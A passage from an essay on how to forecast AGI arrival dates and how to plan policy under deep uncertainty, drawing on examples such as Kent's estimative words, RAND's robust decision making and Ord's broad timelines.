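| No measurable skill | The event is rare, and after an extinction nobody could score the forecast | Forecasters have records on earlier milestones, and each passing year tests the shortest forecasts |
| A duty to justify coercion | It applies when a government uses the number to restrict AI | It applies in the same way, but many uses of a date restrict nobody |

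The biggest difference is in the third row. In *Not Even Wrong*, the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy, proposes that a useful probability is one that evidence can correct. It gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the records would have exposed the mistake. Nothing could expose a mistaken 30% forecast of extinction in the same way, because humanity's survival would be consistent with the 70% chance the forecast gave it.

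Events can partly test forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 20%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of 2.7 (80/30), and if it has, the evidence favours the first by a factor of 3.5 (70/20). But this tests only forecasts that put substantial probability on the near future. Two people who both give AGI a 2% chance by 2030, but disagree about whether the median arrival date is 2060 or 2160, will learn almost nothing for decades about who is right.

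A guess made in ignorance is most misleading, at least in proportion, when the true probability is close to zero. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives the example of somebody who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. A very low number would feel overconfident, so the person says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower. This problem also mostly disappears for AGI, because few forecasters put its chance over the next few decades at one in a million. If the right probability of AGI by 2040 is 30%, someone who says 50% out of the same modesty is wrong by a factor of less than two.

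Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint about AGI forecasts is that nobody agrees what AGI is. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus had together given a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was so weak that the forecast meant little for policy. Forecasters can fix this by publishing a demanding definition along with the date, which doesn't require knowing more about AI.

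### Numbers without reasons

In a March 2024 essay, *Probability Is Not a Substitute for Reasoning*, Ben Landau-Taylor of the research firm Bismarck Analysis made the broader complaint that a number can take the place of the argument it should summarize. He also thinks predictions of AGI are very far from meeting the conditions that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock set out for useful pooled forecasts.

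This complaint applies fully to AGI dates. Suppose three advisers each give AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040, and each would have said 50% without their evidence. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If they all read the same report, the probability should stay at 70%. A reader who sees only the three forecasts can't tell whether 70% or 93% is right.

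Forecasting contests give entrants little reason to explain their forecasts, because explanations don't affect the score. Organizers also need dozens of questions to find out who is skilled, so entrants cannot spend long on each one. Even in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on disagreement about AI risk, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or about an hour and a half per question.

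Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that XPT participants wrote and found no quantitative models behind the forecasts, only speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They still praise the tournament for its transparency, because readers can see how thin the reasoning is. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply pool researchers' numbers.

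That seems too harsh on surveys, which at least show how opinion has shifted, but the emphasis on reasons is right for AGI. People can sensibly rely on an unexplained weather forecast because the forecaster has a long record. Without such a record, readers have to judge a forecast mostly by the reasons given for it.

Reasons also help people learn from a failed forecast. In August 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver explained that Trump had to survive six stages and had about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. After Trump won, titotal could identify the likely mistake, which was treating the stages as independent when a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. From the 2% alone, readers could have concluded only that Silver had been either wrong or unlucky.

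### What words leave unclear

Forecasters who avoid numbers usually use words such as "likely", which readers interpret very differently. The classic account is *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) by Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates. In March 1951, that office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia within the year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent took this to mean a chance of about 65%. According to Collins's *Words of estimative probability*, when Kent asked members of the board responsible for such estimates what they thought it meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

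Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take six. Some colleagues, whom he called poets, thought expecting such precision from language was a mistake. According to an editor's note to the essay, his efforts at quantification "did not prevail". Wark's survey of intelligence staff, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. A standard vocabulary can therefore work for a few words, although Friedman's rounding study suggests that such coarse categories discard some of what good short-run forecasters know.

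On January 28, 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Metaculus users put the chance at 45% that day and 70% two weeks later, and Russia invaded on February 24. Biden's phrase could describe either probability, so someone who relied on it could not have seen the risk rising.

People misread numbers too, but in a different way. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. People can agree on what 15% means and still disagree about whether it is a small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to argue that quantification is a charade, in which experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn them back into vague fears. Yet they needed a number themselves to explain how strange Khan's label was, writing that 15% was about a thousand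 times too high for a techno-optimist.

Putting forecasts into numbers can also reveal a contradiction that is hard to see in words. Suppose a sceptic says that AGI by 2032 is very unlikely, and that AI is also unlikely to run a large company unaided by 2029. The sceptic adds that they would take AGI by 2032 seriously if AI did run such a company. These views sound consistent, but suppose the sceptic puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at 0.1% and the chance of AI running the company at 5%, and would raise the chance of AGI to 20% if that happened. The last two figures imply at least a 1% chance of AGI by 2032 (5% × 20%), ten times the sceptic's estimate. At least one of the three numbers has to change, and working out which one may teach the sceptic something.

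### What happens if forecasters stay silent

People will form expectations about AI even if forecasters publish no numbers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If more cautious forecasters publish nothing, readers will either make their own guesses or hear mainly from people with a commercial interest in AI.

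People who know little about a quantity can still rule out some values. In titotal's example, someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten people and less than a trillion. titotal accepts that this person might do better with a rough estimate than with none, but warns that a made-up number will probably be a poor one and that people should keep track of which results depend on it. A further problem with AGI dates is that they have no natural upper limit, though they cannot be earlier than today.

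The Cosmos Institute replies that institutions often manage without a headline probability. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is, by funding several approaches and setting thresholds for action. This is a fair answer for extinction risk, but timing is harder to leave out. An official considering a four-year safety programme has to judge how likely AGI is to arrive before the programme ends, and that judgement is no better informed if it is left unwritten.

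### Anchoring, copying and borrowed authority

People's estimates can drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment that titotal describes, people gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations after a roulette wheel landed on a high number. In the survey where changing the answer format greatly changed estimates of human extinction, it also lowered estimates of extinction caused by AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million. An irrelevant cue can evidently have a huge effect on people with no firm opinion.

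A famous forecast is a more tempting anchor than a roulette wheel because it might contain information. Suppose five forecasters privately have medians of 2032, 2036, 2040, 2050 and 2060. A well-known expert then publishes 2030, and each of them moves halfway towards it. Their medians become 2031, 2033, 2035, 2040 and 2045. A survey would show that the middle forecast had moved five years earlier and the range had halved, although none of the five had looked at any new evidence about AI.

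Narayanan and Kapoor expect reciprocal scoring to make this worse. The published XPT medians are an obvious starting point for anyone who has to predict other people's forecasts. Later tournaments could then converge on those medians whether or not they were right.

It is unclear how much copying happens. XPT participants could see one another's numbers for months and could earn money by persuading others, yet they hardly changed their forecasts. People with a settled view seem to resist anchors quite well. Officials and journalists who had no view before they saw the number are probably at greater risk. Forecasters can reduce copying by answering before they see anyone else's forecast, or by publishing the date they would give if they deferred to nobody.

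Numbers can also make a guess seem authoritative. The Cosmos Institute cites a chief strategist at a large investment research firm who told CNBC that there was a 50/50 chance of AI destroying humanity by mid-century. Viewers could easily have taken this for a measurement. A title can have the same effect. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing *AI 2027* and had moved to 2028 by the time they published it, but many outlets reported the story as a firm prediction for 2027. Articles that quote Grace's survey likewise tend to give its earlier date and leave out the later one. A caveat can easily fail to reach readers, even if the forecaster stated it clearly.

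### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AI progress, unlike a weather forecast, may affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent.

Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that chip makers, investors and governments could plan around the same schedule. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that schedule.

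A forecast can fulfill itself only if people are able to bring about what it predicts. Chip makers had a measurable target and a fairly good idea of how to reach the next step. AI companies can buy more computing power in response to a forecast date for AGI, but they can't know that it will be enough. Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years did not make it happen.

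In principle, a forecaster can allow for the effect of publishing. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast attracts enough investment to add 0.4 points to the real chance. A forecaster who publishes 20% then makes the real chance 28%. The accurate forecast is the number *p* for which

*p* = 0.20 + 0.4*p*

which is 33%. A warning works in the opposite direction. If a catastrophe has a 30% chance without a forecast, and each published point leads to precautions that remove half a point, the accurate forecast is 20%. Someone who publishes 30% brings the real risk down to 15% and will look too gloomy.

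In this example the exaggerated warning does more good than the accurate one. That gives worried forecasters a reason to overstate the danger, and gives readers a reason to distrust them. An accurate AGI date could also do harm, for instance by convincing rival companies that they are in a race. Proper scoring rules don't measure these consequences. Outside the example, nobody knows how strongly people will respond to a forecast, so a forecaster who adjusted for the response would be adding one guess to another.

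### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters and officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear admitting it will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone or with its uncertainty stated in words or as a numerical range.

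When people were told that a figure was uncertain, they noticed, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that it is fine to give the public numerical uncertainty, because people become appropriately less confident in the number without losing trust in its source.

A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021), covered more countries and included an experiment with 10,519 people on COVID-19 statistics. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. The results were similar in a further study that came closer to forecasting by including estimates of future figures. Expressing uncertainty without numbers could reduce trust in both the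 figure and its source, although this varied between countries.

These experiments make it hard to defend publishing a number without a range on the grounds that the public can't cope with uncertainty. But they mostly tested statistics produced by accepted methods. Readers may see a range of a few percentage points around an official figure as a sign of competence, but see a range of 26 years around an AGI date as a sign that the forecaster has no idea. The experiments also measured trust immediately after people read the figure. For AGI forecasters, the bigger risk to trust may come years later, when a date that people remember as a prediction passes without AGI. A forecaster who had published a range from the start could then defend the forecast more easily.

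### Ways of publishing a forecast

A bare median such as "AGI in 2050" is the hardest kind of forecast to justify, though it is the easiest to repeat. The reader cannot tell from it what would count as AGI, how unsure the forecaster is, or whether any evidence supports the date. Many people will take it to mean that AGI will arrive within a year or two of 2050.

A range corrects that impression, and it can be given as probabilities for successive periods instead of the usual quartiles. Earlier in 2026, before the November revision, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. An official can see from these figures, but not from the median of 2030, that planning for only the most likely term would leave a 65%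 chance of being wrong. A range still doesn't show whether the forecaster's evidence is good, since two people could give the same range for very different reasons.

A forecaster's reasons supply information that a number leaves out, but they take longer to read and are easier to drop from a headline. They should include at least the definition of the event being forecast, the main facts, and what would change the forecaster's mind. Reasons don't guarantee accuracy, since a persuasive argument can be wrong. A good forecaster may also be unable to explain a sound intuition.

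The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's likelihood. The likelihood scale ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, depending on how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. If a likelihood appears without a confidence rating, readers can normally assume that confidence is high. The panel tells its authors to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and to explain why.

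AGI dates would probably get a low rating on this scale, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. LEAP's median and quartiles might then appear with the words "low confidence" beside them. The IPCC's guidance suggests such a forecast would still be worth publishing if the subject matters enough. Lohn's triplets are meant to convey similar information in numbers, but a rating is much easier for experts to produce.

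Sarma and colleagues have made a rough first attempt to rate the robustness of signals about AI progress. They rate trends in computing power and investment as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific timeline predictions as low. These ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. They also rate the general shift towards earlier dates as high because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. That rating is more questionable, since forecasters would produce the same pattern if they copied one another or all reacted to the same product launch.

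A single word such as "low" also combines several aspects of confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a paper by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser that divides confidence into three parts: how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. The third may be the most useful to someone deciding whether to act now or wait, but AGI forecasters seldom publish it. A planner reading Lifland's August forecast for a superhuman AI researcher would have benefited from a warning that one investigation of one company could move the forecast by about three years.

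## Deciding when the probabilities are not trusted

A planner who distrusts every published date for AGI may still have to decide this year whether to prepare. Many such decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose a precaution costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 100 if AGI arrived by a certain date. If the chance of that is *p*, the precaution saves 100*p* on average, so it is worth buying when *p* is above 2%. Two advisers who put the chance at 5% and 40% should therefore both recommend it.

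### When the forecast matters

The 2% is a *break-even probability*, the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. The planner only has to judge whether the chance is above or below it, and a range from 0.5% to 10% does not settle that. If the chance is 0.5%, preparing costs 2 and saves 0.5 on average, a net loss of 1.5. If it is 10%, preparing saves 10 on average, a net gain of 8. This difference seems to favor preparing, but the decision still depends on how seriously the planner takes the top of the range. If only the two ends are considered, preparing is worthwhile when the upper one has at least a 16% chance of being right.

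Changing the precaution can be easier than improving the forecast. If a cheaper version cost 0.4 and worked as well, its break-even probability would be 0.4%, which is below the whole range, so the disagreement would no longer affect the decision. If the original precaution had only a one in four chance of working, its break-even probability would rise to 8%, and the adviser at 5% should reject it while the adviser at 40% should accept it. The planner might do well to find out whether the precaution works before paying for a better forecast of when AGI will arrive.

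Decisions about how much to spend depend more on the forecast. Suppose the same loss of 100 is at stake, and each unit of spending halves the remaining loss. At a 5% chance of AGI, only the first two units save more than they cost. At 40%, the first five do. An agency that bought two units when the real chance was 40% would face an average total cost of 12, compared with 6.25 if it had bought five.

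### Choosing by different rules

These calculations use *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Other rules are meant for people who have no probabilities, or only a range. The table applies several of them to an agency choosing how to prepare for AGI. The values are invented, and higher is better. A policy's *regret* is the difference between its value and that of the best policy for the date when AGI actually arrives.

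| Policy | Value if AGI comes by 2032 | Value if it comes later | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected value at a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 | Lowest expected value if the chance is 10–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Divided budget | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 72 | 60 |
| Slow institution-building | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 50 |

Three respectable decision rules lead to three different policies. If the agency trusts the 20% forecast, it gets the highest expected value from slow institution-building. Under *maximin*, it chooses the emergency programme, because that policy has the best worst result. Under *minimax regret*, it chooses the divided budget, which has the smallest maximum regret.

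Both rules that do without probabilities have serious faults. An agency that followed maximin would choose the emergency programme even if AGI by 2032 had a one in a million chance. It would give up 50 points in almost every future to gain 60 in one it hardly expects. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody wants can change which of the others is best. Suppose the agency also considers an all-out programme worth 110 if AGI comes by 2032 and nothing otherwise. The largest regrets are now 50 for the emergency programme, 70 for the divided budget, 100 for the all-out programme and 110 for slow institution-building. An agency following this rule would therefore switch from the divided budget to the emergency programme, although nothing about either has changed.

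In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, lists minimizing regret among the common mistakes in planning for AGI. He means people who avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made the work obsolete. The formal rule for minimizing regret measures lost value instead of embarrassment, but it also ignores how likely the regret is.

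Another proposal is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but the result then depends on how the possibilities are divided, as it did with the iron cubes. With the two dates in the table, AGI by 2032 gets 50% and the divided budget wins. If the agency splits "later" into the rest of the 2030s, the 2040s and everything after, AGI by 2032 gets only 25%, and slow institution-building wins by 75 to 70.

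An agency with an imprecise probability, here a range of 10% to 50%, can choose the policy whose lowest expected value in that range is highest. Elga conceded that this rule could survive his argument against ranges. Under it the agency chooses the divided budget, but the choice depends heavily on the range. With a range of 10% to 30% the agency would choose slow institution-building, and with 0% to 100% it would choose the emergency programme, as under maximin. The agency could instead minimize how far its policy's expected value can fall below the best policy's at any probability between 10% and 50%. It would then choose slow institution-building, which is never more than 10 points behind the best policy, whereas the divided budget can be 14 points behind.

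A more modest rule discards only the policies that are not best at any probability in the range. The emergency programme is best only if AGI by 2032 has more than a 60% chance, which is outside the range, so the agency can drop it. The other two remain, because slow institution-building is best below 33% and the divided budget is best between 33% and 60%. The agency still has to decide whether the chance is above or below 33%.

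### Testing a plan against many futures

Real plans involve more than three options and two dates. *Robust decision making*, a way of handling them under deep uncertainty, grew out of the search for plans that do reasonably well across many futures, which Lempert and colleagues described in 2003.

Analysts usually predict first and then look for the plan that best fits the prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe two ways this can go wrong. People can get stuck arguing about the prediction, or they can believe it and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Their alternative is to run the analysis backwards, starting from a plan and looking for the futures that would break it. The work has four steps:

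1. The people responsible agree on their goals, propose a plan and list what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to simulate the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures where the plan succeeds from those where it fails.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, compare what each revision costs with what it fixes, and test again.

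The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, went through these steps with RAND. Its 2005 plan was to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. RAND simulated the plan to 2030 in 200 cases, each with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and how well the agency would carry out its projects. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the plan's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

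The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, and the failures depended on changes in three of them occurring together. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to reduce imported water more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan did reasonably well.

RAND then tested a version that kept the same early actions but had the agency compare projected supply with demand every five years and respond if the gap passed a preset limit. Failures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which brought failures down to 25. Adopting every early improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures, but would have been harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, even ratepayers who doubted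 climate change came to support the plan.

Most of the improvement therefore came from a commitment to check and adjust the plan, with no better climate forecast and hardly any extra early spending. These results come from RAND's model and don't show how the plan performed afterwards. The 25 failures in 200 cases mean a 12.5% chance of failure only if all the cases are equally likely.

RAND applied the same method when the US Congress debated renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007. The analysts varied 17 uncertain factors, and two of them largely determined whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured owners. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing, and had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. At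 almost any other level of payment, the guarantee saved money. The analysis applied the reasoning behind a break-even probability to two unknowns at once. Policymakers only had to judge whether Congress would really leave the uninsured with nothing, rather than predict what it would do.

AI policy would be harder to test this way because the equations are in doubt. Water engineers broadly agree on how rainfall becomes supply, so they are mostly unsure about the inputs. Extra runs don't help with doubt about the equations, just as they don't in a timeline model.

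### RAND's advice on AGI

The 2026 RAND report on AGI keeps the idea of preparing for many futures but mostly does without the simulations. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single dates to optimize around. They compare this with defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would take a long time to prepare for. They recommend treating AGI scenarios the same way, including those in which AGI arrives early.

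Sarma and colleagues would start with measures that are useful whenever AGI comes, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They are wary of the argument that officials should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much, since taken far enough it could justify almost any precaution. They accept that being unprepared could be disastrous, but point out that its harms are also easier to see than those of preparing too much. Badly designed rules might entrench the largest companies or discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make.

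For other measures, they match the timing to the kind of evidence that matters.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Stopping and restarting is expensive |
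| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Officials can measure these effects, but have to build the programmes beforehand |

Whether a policy is useful in every scenario also depends on values. Sarma and colleagues treat support for American AI research as worthwhile on any timeline because they want the United States to keep its lead. Someone who thinks the race is the main danger would expect the same policy to do harm, especially if AGI is close, and simulating more arrival dates for AGI would not settle that disagreement.

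The report also recommends explicit triggers for reassessing plans. Officials should reconsider scenarios in which AGI is far off if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But the report warns against letting such indicators trigger policy changes automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what each milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

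One official could say that AI had met the software trigger while another said it was nowhere near, because AI's time horizon depends on the kind of task. If the horizon were ten hours on METR's tasks, Redwood Research's ratios would put it at about 200 hours, or five working weeks, on software tasks that are easy to check, and at three to five hours on typical work at AI companies. The water agency's trigger was much clearer because everyone could measure the gap between supply and demand and had agreed on the limit.

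A trigger also has to leave time to respond. Suppose officials plan to act when the horizon reaches two working weeks, and the danger begins at one working year, a 25-fold increase or about 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, they have 33 months to act. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they have 17, which is too short for a two-year programme. Setting the trigger therefore still requires a forecast, but of how fast a measurable trend will move rather than when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues similarly think that better forecasting is mainly useful for deciding what officials should watch and when they should revisit their plans. They concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready.

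### Planning across a wide spread of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) makes a related case but still uses probabilities. Ord argues that people should spread their belief over a wide range of timelines rather than choose between short and long ones, because well-informed experts disagree and many are themselves very unsure. Ord defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. Ord's median for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years away to more than a hundred.

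Ord argues that people should act even when the distribution is this wide. He gives the example of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor shouldn't just pick the more convenient opinion or wait for the experts to agree, since they may not agree until the eruption begins. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will take years.

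The two kinds of preparation differ because the world will change before a later arrival. If transformative AI comes in 2028, today's governments and companies will probably still be in charge. By 2035, other companies could be leading with different technical methods, and mass unemployment could have made slowing AI popular. Ord therefore warns against giving up principles to please whoever is in power now, and against ruling out every policy that could not pass today.

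Ord thinks governments give too little attention to the possibility that transformative AI arrives early, while people who already work on AI risk may plan too heavily around it. Many valuable projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book, take years to have an effect. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI before then. If transformative AI would make the book useless, that chance lowers the book's expected value by only 20%.

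One reader replied that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, arguing that early scenarios are riskier, easier to plan for concretely, and have fewer people working on them, and that this work tends to remain useful if AI comes later. The reader gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. Even if automation would make a five-year project worthless, the project would be a better choice than a quick one if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good. At Ord's 20%, it would have to do more than 1.25 times as much. A project with ten times the benefit exceeds both thresholds, so the choice may depend less on the date than on how much more valuable early work is.

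Ord agrees that early work has special advantages, but he would spread the effort across people instead of asking each person to hedge, because the danger is that everybody makes the same bet. He thinks somebody well placed to influence policy this year should do that, and somebody with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not abandon it.

### Whether probabilities come back in

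Critics object that these methods only hide the probabilities. Planners who leave out a scenario in effect give it a probability of zero, and calling a scenario "plausible" implies a judgement of its probability. Counting failures gives every simulated case the same weight. If RAND's analysts had run twice as many of the cases in which the water plan failed, the failure rate would have risen from 60% to 75% with no new information about the climate.

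Dividing a budget has the same effect. Suppose an agency spends 30% of its money on early AGI and 70% on later AGI, and doubling the money for either date always adds the same amount of value if AGI comes then. This division is best for someone who gives early AGI a 30% chance, so the agency is spending as if it held that probability, even if it says it has none.

This last argument is weaker than it seems, because the budget reflects both how likely the agency thinks each date is and how much it thinks the money can achieve. Nobody can infer one from the budget without knowing the other. For example, if each doubling does twice as much good when AGI comes early, the same division is best for somebody who gives early AGI only an 18% chance.

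In a discussion of *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, one defender concedes that choosing scenarios can be arbitrary and that dwelling on wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. But they argue that there are systematic ways to find the scenarios that matter, and that using them with some judgement is still better than the usual practice. RAND's search for the conditions behind the water plan's failures is one such method. Analysts would have found the same three conditions if they had run the dry cases twice as often, but they could find only conditions within the limits they had set.

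In a similar dispute about climate scenarios, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters proposed giving future emissions scenarios a single set of best-estimate probabilities. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Climate change*, replied that this could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty and lead to costly adjustments later. Lempert, who helped develop robust decision making, goes further in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), arguing that seeking predictions can itself be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. But without probabilities, readers may assume that an extreme scenario is as likely as a moderate one.

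The better defence is that planners can bring probabilities in later and need them to be less exact. In the example of the three policies, the divided budget has the highest expected value if the chance of AGI by 2032 is between 33% and 60%. An official who believes 35% and another who believes 55% can approve it together without settling their disagreement. A third official who believes 20% would prefer slow institution-building, and the three can then argue about whether the chance is above or below 33%. That threshold is still a probability, but planners can calculate it from what the policies would achieve, without forecasting AGI.
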